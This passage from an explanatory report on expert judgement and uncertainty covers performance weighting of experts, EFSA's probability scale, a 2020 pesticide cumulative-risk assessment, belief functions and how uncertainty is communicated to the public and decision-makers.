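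Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which analysts calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and check the combined answers on the rest. In 2008, the decision scientist Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies, holding back one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine, a result that chance alone would match or beat about one time in five. Cooke objected that the test was biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight on that same question.

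In 2017, Colson and Cooke instead held back a fifth of the seed questions in 33 newer studies, and performance weights scored higher overall than equal weights in 26. That would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. A regulator who would rather have a range that is too wide than one that misses the truth could therefore reasonably choose equal weights.

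*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three other studies in which weighting experts equally worked as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. It also reports an objection by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ten seed questions are far too few for that, although they are enough to identify an expert who is badly wrong.

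Seed questions are an even weaker test of experts if they resemble one another. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent, but the answers to real seed questions often share a cause. If twenty seed questions all concern food prices in the same year, one oil shock could push most of the prices above what any sensible expert expected. In Calleo's simulations, a threshold meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the usual score was used.

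Calleo estimated that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair has a remaining correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number carries no more information than about 15 independent questions. In 45 published studies, allowing for plausible amounts of dependence shifted more than 5% of the total weight among experts in 29% to 44% of cases. Some of the 227 experts who failed Colson and Cooke's test may therefore have been better calibrated than they looked. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but whether an individual expert passes can still depend on how the analyst models the dependence.

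More seeds seem to help if they are varied. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that the weights did worse than a simpler weighting when there were five seeds per subject, but better when there were fifty. Performance weights are easiest to defend when analysts have many seeds that come from different sources and closely resemble the real question. Without such seeds, equal weights are safer, and analysts lose little by using them.

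### EFSA's probability scale

Most assessments don't need a full probability distribution. To give the probability that a yes-or-no conclusion is true, or that a quantity exceeds some limit, EFSA's assessors can choose a range from a standard scale. Benford and colleagues adapted this scale from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | Almost impossible |
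| 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 33–66% | About as likely as not |
| 66–90% | Likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely |
| 99–100% | Almost certain |

The scale also includes "more likely than not" for any probability above 50%. If assessors cannot give a range narrower than 0% to 100%, they must report the answer as "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown".

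Assessors choose the numbers first and use the words only to communicate them. They must give the range beside the term, as in "likely (66–90% probability)", and must not use the term for any other range. They may combine neighbouring ranges, specify their own or give a single figure. If they are very unsure, they can start with the whole scale and cross out the ranges they don't find credible.

"Inconclusive" means that the assessor cannot exclude any part of the probability scale, and so has said nothing about how likely the answer is. This differs from a probability of 50%, which a decision-maker can use because it means the assessor considers the answer as likely as heads on a coin toss.

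The scale is for uncertainty, not variability. Assessors can use it for the probability that the 95th percentile of melamine intake exceeds the tolerable daily intake, but not for the share of children whose intake exceeds that limit. If they expect 5% to 10% of children to exceed the limit, calling this "very unlikely" would confuse the proportion of children with the assessors' uncertainty about that proportion.

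### When a quick group judgement is enough

A Sheffield workshop takes at least a day for one quantity, and a practised group may manage four to six in two days. No panel has time to do this for every uncertainty on its list. Benford and colleagues recommend using quick judgements to find the few uncertainties that most affect the conclusion, and formal elicitation for those few. A working group can make quick judgements in an ordinary meeting, though its members still need basic training, a well-defined question, a review of the evidence and a written record of their reasons.

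A quick judgement can also be enough for the final answer if more precision would not change the decision. Suppose a ministry will restrict a product if the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If a working group agrees that the probability is between 33% and 66%, a formal workshop is unlikely to change what the ministry does. But if the group's range is 5% to 15%, a workshop could determine whether the ministry restricts the product.

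EFSA also has a semi-formal method, which simplifies the Sheffield method and uses the members of an existing working group as the experts. Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)*, report that EFSA's working groups use it often. Sahlin and colleagues taught 12 courses for EFSA in 2022 and 2023, with 149 participants. Twenty-four participants took the courses on the Sheffield method and 14 took the courses on the semi-formal method, but only five took the course on Cooke's method and five took the course on Delphi.

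Training has become easier to get. In 2014, EFSA knew of no self-study course for experts, but it now offers one that takes a few hours. Lund University's *Commissioned training in Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2025) reports that the first course in a new four-year programme for EFSA is complete.

### Signs of a poor elicitation

Inexperienced experts tend to put the median exactly halfway between the limits, and the quartiles halfway between the median and each limit, which is a common sign of anchoring. In the bacteria example, the halfway point would have been about 2,500, five times the highest median anyone gave. Quartiles should usually be closer to the median than to the limits, because the limits are values the expert hardly expects to see.

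A group range much narrower than the private answers suggest is a reason for suspicion. EFSA advises the elicitor to calculate an equal-weight average of the private distributions as a reference, without showing it to the experts. Discussion can justify a narrower result if someone brought new information or corrected a mistake, and the record should then include the argument. Otherwise, the experts may have become more confident only because they agreed.

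A dominant expert can be detected in a similar way, because the final distribution closely matches that person's private answer and the others moved towards it without giving a reason. A good elicitor notices this during the discussion and asks the quieter members to explain their original figures. Hidden conflicts of interest are harder to handle, because experts may give strategic answers under any protocol. In that case, EFSA advises reconsidering who is on the panel.

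With Cooke's method, analysts can remove one expert or one seed question at a time and recalculate. If the answer changes a lot, it depends too heavily on that expert or question. For a group judgement, the main evidence is the difference between the private answers and the final one. If a working group discusses a probability before anyone has written one down, it loses that evidence, even if it keeps careful minutes.

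## Judging overall uncertainty and what cannot be quantified

A calculation combines only the uncertainties included in it. Assessors have to judge the rest before they can state their overall uncertainty, which covers every source they have identified.

### What a calculation leaves out

Model uncertainty is often the largest omission. It is uncertainty about how far a model's result is from the truth because the model simplifies the real process. The five curves for benzopyrene all fitted the data but diverged at low doses. A confidence interval around any one of them would have reflected the scatter in the data but not the uncertainty about which curve was right. The choice of data causes the same problem, as when EFSA and BfR based their limits for bisphenol A on different studies.

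Some experts say they can't give a probability that a model is correct. Benford and colleagues agree, because no model is entirely correct. They instead ask how far the true value might be from the model's result, a question experts can answer without listing every alternative model. Running several models also helps. Modelling teams given the same problem have sometimes reached very different answers, but agreement between models proves little if they share a doubtful assumption.

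Calculations also tend to treat uncertainties as independent, even when learning about one would change the judgement of another. This can make the result far too high or too low.

### Three ways to include the rest

Benford and colleagues give assessors three options:

1. Judge all the uncertainties together, without a calculation. This is the quickest and roughest option, and the usual one for urgent work.
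2. Calculate the effect of some uncertainties, then adjust the resulting probability by judgement to allow for the others.
3. Calculate the effect of some uncertainties, express the others as a separate distribution, and combine the two by calculation. This takes longest but is the most reliable if the assessors can specify how the two fit together.

The second option risks anchoring. Suppose a calculation gives a median exposure of 4 units and a 95th percentile of 8, and the safe dose is 10. If the distribution is lognormal, exposure has a 1.5% chance of exceeding the safe dose. After considering what the calculation left out, the assessors have no reason to think the result is too high or too low, but they are only 90% sure that it is within a factor of three of the truth.

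Combining the two distributions by calculation raises the chance from 1.5% to 12%. Assessors who instead adjust the 1.5% by judgement could easily stop at 3% or 4%. Benford and colleagues advise them to make a first adjustment, discuss what might require a larger one, and then revise their figure.

The 12% also depends on the two uncertainties being independent. The chance would be 20% if they always pushed the result in the same direction and about 0.01% if they always offset each other. Assessors who can't describe the dependence can use probability bounds analysis, which starts from a limit on the probability for each input and calculates a limit for the result that holds for any form of dependence. They can also adjust the final probability to allow for it.

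Assessors may also feel unsure of the probability they have just given. Under the guidance, they should then widen the range, or discuss the judgement once more and change it if necessary. They don't need to give a probability about that probability, because the second could be uncertain too, and so on without end.

### Pesticide residues in 2020

People eat residues of many pesticides at once, and EU law requires regulators to consider the combined effects when suitable methods exist. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have acute effects* (Craig, Dujardin and colleagues, 2020) used the third option for two short-term effects on the nervous system. One effect, caused by 47 of the pesticides, was inhibition of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need. The other was impaired movement and coordination, for which the assessment covered 100 pesticides.

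The assessment used margins of exposure, in this case the NOAEL divided by a person's intake. For several pesticides, the reciprocals add:

1 ÷ combined margin = 1 ÷ margin₁ + 1 ÷ margin₂ + …

Two pesticides with margins of 300 and 150 therefore have a combined margin of 100. EU member states had agreed that regulators should consider action if the combined margin was below 100 at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, a level that only one daily intake in a thousand exceeds. A lower margin "does not automatically indicate risk", according to *Chemical Food Safety in Europe Under the Spotlight*. The member states accepted this threshold on condition that the assumptions behind the calculation were cautious enough, so someone had to assess how cautious they were.

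EFSA and a Dutch institute simulated daily intakes for ten groups of adults, children and toddlers, using residues that inspectors measured from 2014 to 2016. For the enzyme effect, the margin was below 100 in eight of the ten groups. The two institutes' programs gave almost identical results, such as 92 and 95 for German adults. Comparing the programs was a useful check for programming errors, but it did not show that the model was right, because both used the same data and essentially the same model.

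The experts then listed 34 sources of uncertainty and estimated the effect of each. They judged how much the margin for German adults would change if perfect information resolved all the uncertainties about exposure. They expressed the answer as a multiplier, then did the same for toxicology. A multiplier above 1 means the simulation had underestimated the margin. Their judgements for the enzyme effect, from a Sheffield workshop with seven experts, were as follows. The last row gives approximate medians of the curves fitted to those judgements.

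| | Exposure | Toxicology |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible range of the multiplier | 0.9 to 3 | 0.5 to 6 |
| Probability that it is below 1 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Probability that it is above 2 | 30% | 75% |
| Median of the fitted curve | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The experts expected multipliers above 1 because many of the model's assumptions were deliberately cautious. For example, where nobody had measured the effect of processing, the model counted all the residue in the raw crop as reaching the consumer. Many of the animal studies also gave the pesticide by stomach tube, which tends to make it look more toxic than it is in food. Some assumptions could instead understate the risk. The model added up intake over a single day, although the effect of organophosphates, the main pesticides involved, can build up over several days.

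For German adults, 95 × 1.7 × 2.7 is about 436. A Monte Carlo simulation with the full distributions gave a median of 429. The experts' multipliers also made the intervals much wider:

| Group | Simulated margin (95% interval) | Margin with the experts' multipliers (95% interval) | Calculated probability that it is below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German adults | 95 (73–120) | 429 (152–1,013) | 0.3% |
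| French children | 59 (46–74) | 271 (97–633) | 2.9% |
| Bulgarian children | 49 (36–63) | 218 (77–518) | 6.8% |
| Dutch toddlers | 40 (33–50) | 183 (66–424) | 11.7% |

In all ten groups, the original interval lies entirely below the adjusted one. The original intervals mainly covered sampling variability in the food surveys and residue tests, and they were narrow because the samples were fairly large. If the experts were right, the likely values for German adults lie above the original interval of 73 to 120.

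The last step was to allow for dependence and for differences between German adults and the other groups. The experts found dependence too hard to judge in their heads, so they had the simulation rerun with correlations from −1 to +1 between the exposure and toxicology multipliers. With perfect positive correlation, probabilities below 0.25% rose more than sevenfold, while those above 5% rose less than twofold.

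Craig and colleagues were more than 99% certain that the combined margin for the enzyme effect was not below 100 for each of the four adult groups. Their certainty was above 95% for two groups of children and one of toddlers, above 90% for one group of children and one of toddlers, and above 80% for the remaining toddlers, presumably the Dutch ones. For the effect on movement, their certainty was above 99% for the adults and one group of children, and above 95% for all the other groups.

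The experts' judgement therefore reversed the simulation's result for eight groups. For German adults, any multiplier above 1.06 raises the margin from 95 to more than 100, so the reversal hardly depends on the exact figure. For Dutch toddlers, the combined multiplier must be at least 2.5 for the margin to reach 100. The experts' median was about 4.6, but if the true figure were 2, the toddlers' margin would be only 80.

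The exposure multiplier has some independent support. When the analysts assumed that no residue survived processing wherever data were missing, the margins for the enzyme effect rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. That assumption is extreme, but it doesn't include the further effect of washing and peeling. The toxicology multiplier is larger and depends more on judgement. Surprisingly, the experts gave only a 1% chance that better information on exposure would lower the margin, although they had themselves listed omissions that would lower it, such as foods other than the 30 crops in the model.

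The experts also ran out of time, and only two of the seven had given their final judgements on movement when the three-day meeting ended. One of the exposure experts later drafted a consensus for both effects, which the others could revise by email, but a draft can also anchor the judgements of the people revising it.

A companion assessment, *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* (Craig, Dujardin and colleagues, 2020), combined simulation with expert judgement for long-term effects on the thyroid. *Specific effects on the thyroid* (Crivellente, Hernández‐Jerez and colleagues, 2024) changed the criteria for deciding which pesticides belong in the thyroid groups, so that only changes pathologists can see in the tissue now count as signs of the effects. Group membership was also one of the uncertainties in the nervous system assessment.

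### What stays outside the number

Sometimes assessors can't give even a rough range for an uncertainty, as one of the melamine assessors found with the tolerable daily intake. The result is then conditional on an assumption. If the assessors calculate a 5% probability that exposure exceeds the tolerable intake, they have to report it as "5%, assuming that the tolerable intake is correct". If they leave out the assumption, readers will usually take the unquantified uncertainty to have no effect.

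Even a little knowledge about the assumption is useful. Suppose the assessors are at least 90% sure that the tolerable intake is correct. In the worst case, exposure would always exceed the correct value when the official one is wrong, and the overall probability would be 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. In the best case, it would never do so, and the probability would be 4.5%. A decision-maker can use this range, but the upper end would be 100% if the assessors could say nothing about the assumption.

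Benford and colleagues forbid assessors from calling an unquantified uncertainty "minor" or "unlikely to matter". Assessors who can make that judgment know something about the uncertainty's size, so they should include it in the probability, at least approximately. If they can't, they should report where the uncertainty arises, what causes it, why they couldn't quantify it, what they assumed and how someone could reduce it.

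Once decision-makers have accepted a question, the uncertainty analysis does not cover whether it was the right one to ask. Craig and colleagues did not assess harm to the developing brain, because companies' applications for approval contained too little data on it. "More than 95% certain" therefore refers to the margin for two effects, not to the safety of toddlers in general. This limit matters because one of the pesticides that contributed most to the enzyme effect was chlorpyrifos, whose approval the EU had refused to renew in January 2020, partly over concerns about brain development.

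No assessment can include unknown unknowns, which are things nobody involved has thought of. Benford and colleagues consider this limitation so general that individual reports needn't mention it. That is reasonable in an established field, where decision-makers have some experience of how often surprises happen. In a new field they lack that experience, so a one-sentence reminder is worth including.

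### EFSA's answers to its critics

During the consultation and trial of EFSA's guidance, people raised more than two dozen objections to putting numbers on uncertainty. The table lists some of the most important, with replies from Benford and colleagues.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| It requires a lot of data. | Experts can judge any well-defined question if they have at least some relevant evidence. |
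| Subjective judgement is unscientific. | All scientific assessment involves judgement, even with good data. |
| The numbers are too precise. | Experts who feel this should adjust their judgements. |
| Different experts will give different numbers. | They will differ in any case, and numbers make this visible. |
| Cautious assumptions are enough. | Choosing one already means judging how likely it is to hold and whether that is acceptable. |
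| Nobody can list all the possible answers. | A well-defined answer can have a probability without such a list, though people tend to underestimate the alternatives they lump together. |
| Uncertainty is by definition unquantifiable, as Frank Knight argued. | Knight himself recognised subjective probability as an option. |
| There is no evidence. | Then there can be no probability, and no scientific conclusion either. |

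The replies on subjectivity and disagreement are convincing, because a verbal conclusion depends on the same judgements without making them explicit. The reply on precision is weaker because it relies on experts noticing that their ranges are too narrow, and Alpert and Raiffa's experiment showed that overconfident people usually don't notice.

The reply to Knight shows that people can state a probability for any well-defined question, but it doesn't show that the number will be useful. For example, someone can bet on a horse they know nothing about. The last reply covers cases where assessors have no evidence, but more often they have a little evidence of doubtful relevance. A single probability may then not tell the decision-maker enough.

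### Strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher and former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, objects that a probability depends on background knowledge that the number doesn't show. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) quotes him as writing that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk". Aven still lets assessors give probabilities, but wants them to report how strong the knowledge behind each one is.

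Aven and his colleague Roger Flage proposed a simple test for the strength of knowledge. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and scientists understand the process well. It is weak if the opposite is true of any of these.

Suppose a factory makes ten batches of food using a well-studied process that contaminates one batch in ten at random. A second factory uses a new process, and experts give a 10% probability that it contaminates every batch. Someone who eats from one batch faces a 10% probability of contamination in both cases. But testing a single batch would show whether the second factory's process contaminates every batch, while at the first factory it would provide no information about the other nine. An official who has time to wait should test the new process, but the 10% figure alone doesn't show this.

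Strength of knowledge is therefore most useful for deciding whether to gather more evidence or choose a measure that is easy to reverse, and less useful when somebody has to act at once. Officials given "10%, weak knowledge" can't tell whether to treat the risk as 5% or 30%, and two of them may read it differently. EFSA would have the assessors widen the range themselves, since they know the evidence better than officials do. Assessors could do that and still report why the range is wide.

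### Ranges of probability

The theory of imprecise probability includes the width of the range in the mathematics by having an assessor give a lower and an upper probability. These can be read as prices for a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the most the assessor would pay for the ticket, and the upper is the least they would accept to sell it. An assessor with a lower probability of 2% and an upper of 20% would buy at 2 cents or less, sell at 20 cents or more, and not trade at prices in between. EFSA already uses a simple version when it lets experts give a range such as "10–33%", and Benford and colleagues classify probability bounds analysis as a special case of the theory.

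When the evidence is thin, a range represents it better than a single figure, but the range helps an official decide only if both ends lead to the same choice. Suppose a restriction costs €10 million and would prevent €200 million of harm if a product turns out to be dangerous. Judged by expected cost, the restriction is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 5%. If the range is 1% to 4%, the expected harm is at most €8 million, so the official can leave the product unrestricted. If the range is 2% to 20%, the expected harm is between €4 million and €40 million, so the range doesn't show whether the restriction is worthwhile.

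A cautious official would use the upper end and impose the restriction, while one who worries more about needless costs might not. Supporters of ranges think this is right, because the decision-maker should choose how cautious to be. Critics answer that the official has to decide anyway, and so will act as if the probability were either above or below 5%. They argue that assessors, who know the evidence, could at least have said which they thought more likely.

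Extreme ranges also prevent assessors from learning from evidence. If an assessor starts with every probability between 0% and 100% and updates each one with Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, the results still cover the whole range, however strong the evidence. Assessors can learn only if they rule out some probabilities at the start.

### Belief functions

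Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants analysts to use two further measures. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Both measures come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

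Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance about the unseen faces. If asked for a probability, the same person might say 1/3, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star.

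Probability can describe this die too. If each unseen face has a chance *q* of having a star, the probability of rolling a star is (1 + 3*q*) ÷ 6. This ranges from 1/6 when *q* is zero, which is the belief, to 4/6 when *q* is one, which is the plausibility. The answer of 1/3 assumes that *q* is also 1/3, although three faces are little evidence for that. Reporting belief and plausibility makes this assumption visible, but it doesn't settle whether to accept a bet that is worth taking only if the chance of a star is above 1/4.

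Their advantage is clearer when experts give ambiguous answers. Suppose one expert is 15% confident that an event will happen and another is 20% confident. The remaining 85% and 80% could represent evidence that it won't happen or ignorance, and the combined result depends heavily on which they mean. Lohn is writing about estimates of AI catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to any event.

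If the rest of each expert's weight is evidence against the event, their agreement that it will happen has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and their agreement that it won't has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the two agreement weights by their sum, 0.71, while Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

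| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two answers can therefore produce a belief of 3% or 32%. This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, as Lohn recommends, and to be cautious about the combined figures, because an analyst who doesn't ask can choose the result by choosing an interpretation.

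Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the two figures as separate reasons to doubt the event. If the experts had read the same articles, the rule would count the same evidence twice. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, which gives about 17% for these two experts.

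Dempster's rule can also fail when experts disagree strongly. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so the rule discards the others and assigns it 100% belief, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

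Defenders of the rule reply that the doctors caused the problem by completely ruling out each other's diagnosis, and that multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same answer. They have a point. If each doctor moves one percentage point of belief from the preferred diagnosis to ignorance, the combined belief in a tumour falls from 100% to 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. But a method this sensitive to one percentage point is risky when experts can give only rough numbers. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty, but in Zadeh's original case it assigns almost all the belief to ignorance.

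Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that there are several combination rules with different and sometimes strange results. He also accepts that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Belief and plausibility are also harder to check. Seed questions can show that an expert's 90% intervals miss too often, but a claim with a belief of 17% and a plausibility of 67% is compatible with a wide range of results. Lohn mainly wants clearer communication, so he would have policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. Experts can answer these two added questions without using either combination rule.

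## Reporting uncertainty to decision-makers and the public

Assessors who have agreed on a probability still have to explain it to people who were not in the discussion. Officials, journalists and consumers can interpret the same sentence differently, and a short summary can easily leave out a condition that the number depends on.

### What a report must contain

EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, a summary of the rules for its assessors, requires a report to list the sources of uncertainty and explain how the assessors found, evaluated and combined them. The report must also show which parts rest on data and which on expert judgement. The conclusion gives the overall result for everything the assessors could quantify and describes whatever they could not.

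*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) says that the abstract should state how much the uncertainty affects the conclusion and where most of it comes from, because press officers need to find this easily. It also advises assessors to usually round their figures to one or two significant digits, and to avoid giving a probability for only one value, since readers tend to anchor on it. For example, "a 5% probability that exposure exceeds the safe dose" doesn't show whether the excess would be trivial or enormous. Adding the probability of exceeding five times the safe dose would show how likely a large excess is.

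### EFSA's guidance for communicators

The 2019 guidance is mainly for EFSA's communications staff, who write news stories and other supporting material for about a tenth of the more than 500 assessments and reports EFSA publishes each year. According to EFSA's *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, the guidance was the first official EFSA publication that sociologists and psychologists helped develop.

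Hart and colleagues divide readers into three levels. The entry level is roughly the general public and the media, the informed level is policymakers and campaign groups, and the technical level is scientists, risk assessors and industry. Communicators write for the entry and informed levels, and assessors write for the technical level. For each message, the communicator fills in a template with the assessors' help to identify which of eight forms the assessors used to express uncertainty. There is separate advice for each form. The table summarises this advice for entry-level readers, with examples from EFSA.

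| What the assessors provide | What to tell entry-level readers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion without any stated uncertainty | The same conclusion in the same words | A mould toxin in feed is a low health risk for pigs |
| A source of uncertainty | That it exists, in the assessors' words | Limited data on exposure to the toxin |
| A verbal rating of uncertainty | The same rating, and that the conclusion allows for it | "Very high uncertainty" about exposure |
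| No conclusion | That experts could not reach one, and briefly why | Too little data on cattle and cats |
| A single probability | The probability and exactly what it refers to | 50% certain that there are 10,000 to 200,000 infested tulips in EU greenhouses |
| A range of probabilities | The numbers first, then any verbal term | 66–90% certain (likely) that ageing has contributed to the rise in *Listeria* cases |
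| A probability distribution | A central estimate and one or two ranges | Pregnant cows at slaughter (below) |
| A distribution covering both variability and uncertainty | One result of interest, with its range | A pesticide exceeds the safe level on 10 of 10,000 toddler-days, with 95% certainty of 1 to 40 |

The case of the pregnant cows shows how the levels differ. An entry-level version could read:

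*Experts estimate that 16 in every 100 dairy cows slaughtered in the EU in 2015 were pregnant. They had limited data. They are 50% certain that the true figure was between 9 and 27, and 98% certain that it was between 2 and 60.*

An informed version would add how the experts reached the figure:

*Ten experts surveyed slaughterhouses in their own countries. Six of them then used the surveys and other evidence to estimate the EU average for 2015, which they put at 16 pregnant cows per 100. They are 50% certain that it was between 9 and 27, and 98% certain that it was between 2 and 60. These ranges describe uncertainty about the average. They do not describe differences between slaughterhouses.*

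This version could include a box plot if the text explained every part of it. A technical version might be:

*Mean prevalence of pregnancy in dairy cows at slaughter, EU, 2015: median 16 per 100; 25th to 75th percentile, 9 to 27; 1st to 99th percentile, 2 to 60. Method: elicitation from six experts, informed by slaughterhouse surveys. The annex contains the full distribution and the list of uncertainties.*

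All three versions include the range of 2 to 60. A headline with only the 16 would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

The pesticide example is less successful. Its entry-level text gives the experts' certainty as 95%, but the model behind that figure covered only five sources of uncertainty. Only the informed version mentions that the experts judged the others separately, so an entry-level reader would reasonably take the 95% to cover all of them.

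### Choosing the words

Communicators must not replace the assessors' numbers with words. They should write "90% certain" instead of "90% probability", because most people think of probability as how often something happens. A reader could take "a 10% probability of harm" to mean that one person in ten will fall ill, when the experts meant a one-in-ten chance that the substance is harmful at all. For the same reason, the guidance reserves percentages for certainty and uses frequencies for how many people or animals are affected, as in "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep would be affected". Some readers may take "90% certain" to mean that nine out of ten experts agreed, so the text should make clear that it is the group's joint judgement.

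Every range needs a stated probability. Writers should avoid hedges such as "about" or "up to" because people interpret them differently. They should also use "central estimate" instead of "best estimate", since "best" encourages readers to ignore the rest of the range. If they mention uncertainties in a message, they must also say that the conclusion already allows for them.

The most debatable rule is that entry-level messages should give the certainty of the more likely outcome. An assessment that found a 5% probability of unsafe exposure would be reported as "95% certain that exposure is safe". This avoids the misleading phrase "5% certain", but it leaves the 5% risk unstated, which may matter most to someone deciding whether to act. At the informed level, communicators explain why the less likely outcome might still occur. A message to an official should give both figures.

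### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used the same two scales to express uncertainty since a 2010 guidance note. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). Confidence rises with both, but there is no formula. The likelihood scale has seven terms for findings with a probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" means between 33% and 66%.

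The ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 99.5% is "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain" at once. EFSA's version of the scale has no overlaps. An official who reads both bodies' reports must remember that "likely" means at most 90% in EFSA's but can mean 99% in the other's.

The confidence scale has no numbers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on the panel's fifth assessment, objects that "high confidence" after a general statement seems to add little more than "we think that".

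The two scales are also hard to keep separate. If authors call an outcome "very likely" with only medium confidence, a reader can't tell whether to use 90% or something lower. Hart and colleagues cite the objection that an event can hardly be called extremely likely with low confidence, because its probability should already reflect the quality of the evidence. Aven, who wants assessors to report the strength of knowledge beside each probability, would disagree.

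*Confident, likely, or both* analyses three special reports that the panel published after its fifth assessment. It notes earlier criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently, and finds that the marked growth in the use of confidence terms has continued. Authors are therefore relying more on the confidence scale, which has no numbers.

The panel has discussed changes for its seventh assessment. In the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), the panel's chair proposed holding a workshop on assessment methods in October 2025, partly to find out whether systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. He wanted recommendations before the authors first met, because changes are harder to introduce once work has started. The workshop took place in February 2026, after work on the assessment had begun.

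IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing that the panel has not endorsed, still refers to the 2010 note as the current guidance. It suggests supplementing the note with GRADE, a system from medicine that rates a body of evidence on risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. GRADE would give authors a clearer basis for calling evidence "robust", but it also produces ordered categories, so the confidence scale would still lack numbers. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a January 2026 preprint by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, proposes an updated confidence framework for evidence on whether climate policies work. Its co-authors include Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note.

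### How readers interpret the terms

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw sentences that included numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Interpretations varied widely, and the ranges people gave for different terms overlapped. Consulting the table helped only slightly. Numbers in the sentences brought answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped people distinguish between the terms.

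Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Printing numbers beside the words reduced the error in every country. The improvement is unsurprising, since readers can simply repeat a printed number, but it is still a strong argument against putting definitions in a footnote or annex.

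The order of words and numbers also affects how people interpret a probability. Sarah Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" came first, with or without the number, people more often chose outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it, as if the word meant something would not happen. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. EFSA puts the number first for this reason.

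Readers can misread numerical ranges too. In two studies that Hart and colleagues reviewed, about a fifth of participants focused on an extreme value when they saw a range. Readers are less likely to assume that every value in a range is equally likely when it comes with a central estimate and a stated probability. Graphs do not always help. In one experiment with temperature forecasts, people thought a graph of the uncertainty showed how much the temperature would change during the day. Fewer people were confused when they read the same information in a sentence.

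Most of this research tested students or volunteers from the general public. Of the 57 papers that Hart and colleagues reviewed, only four tested decision-makers, their advisers or organised interest groups. Only one paper explicitly asked participants what a forecast said, while nearly all the others asked what participants themselves thought after reading it. Nobody had tested a format EFSA recommends, which gives a range for how often something happens and how certain the experts are about that range. The advice to include numbers is well supported, but much of the more detailed advice on wording rests on judgement.

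### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

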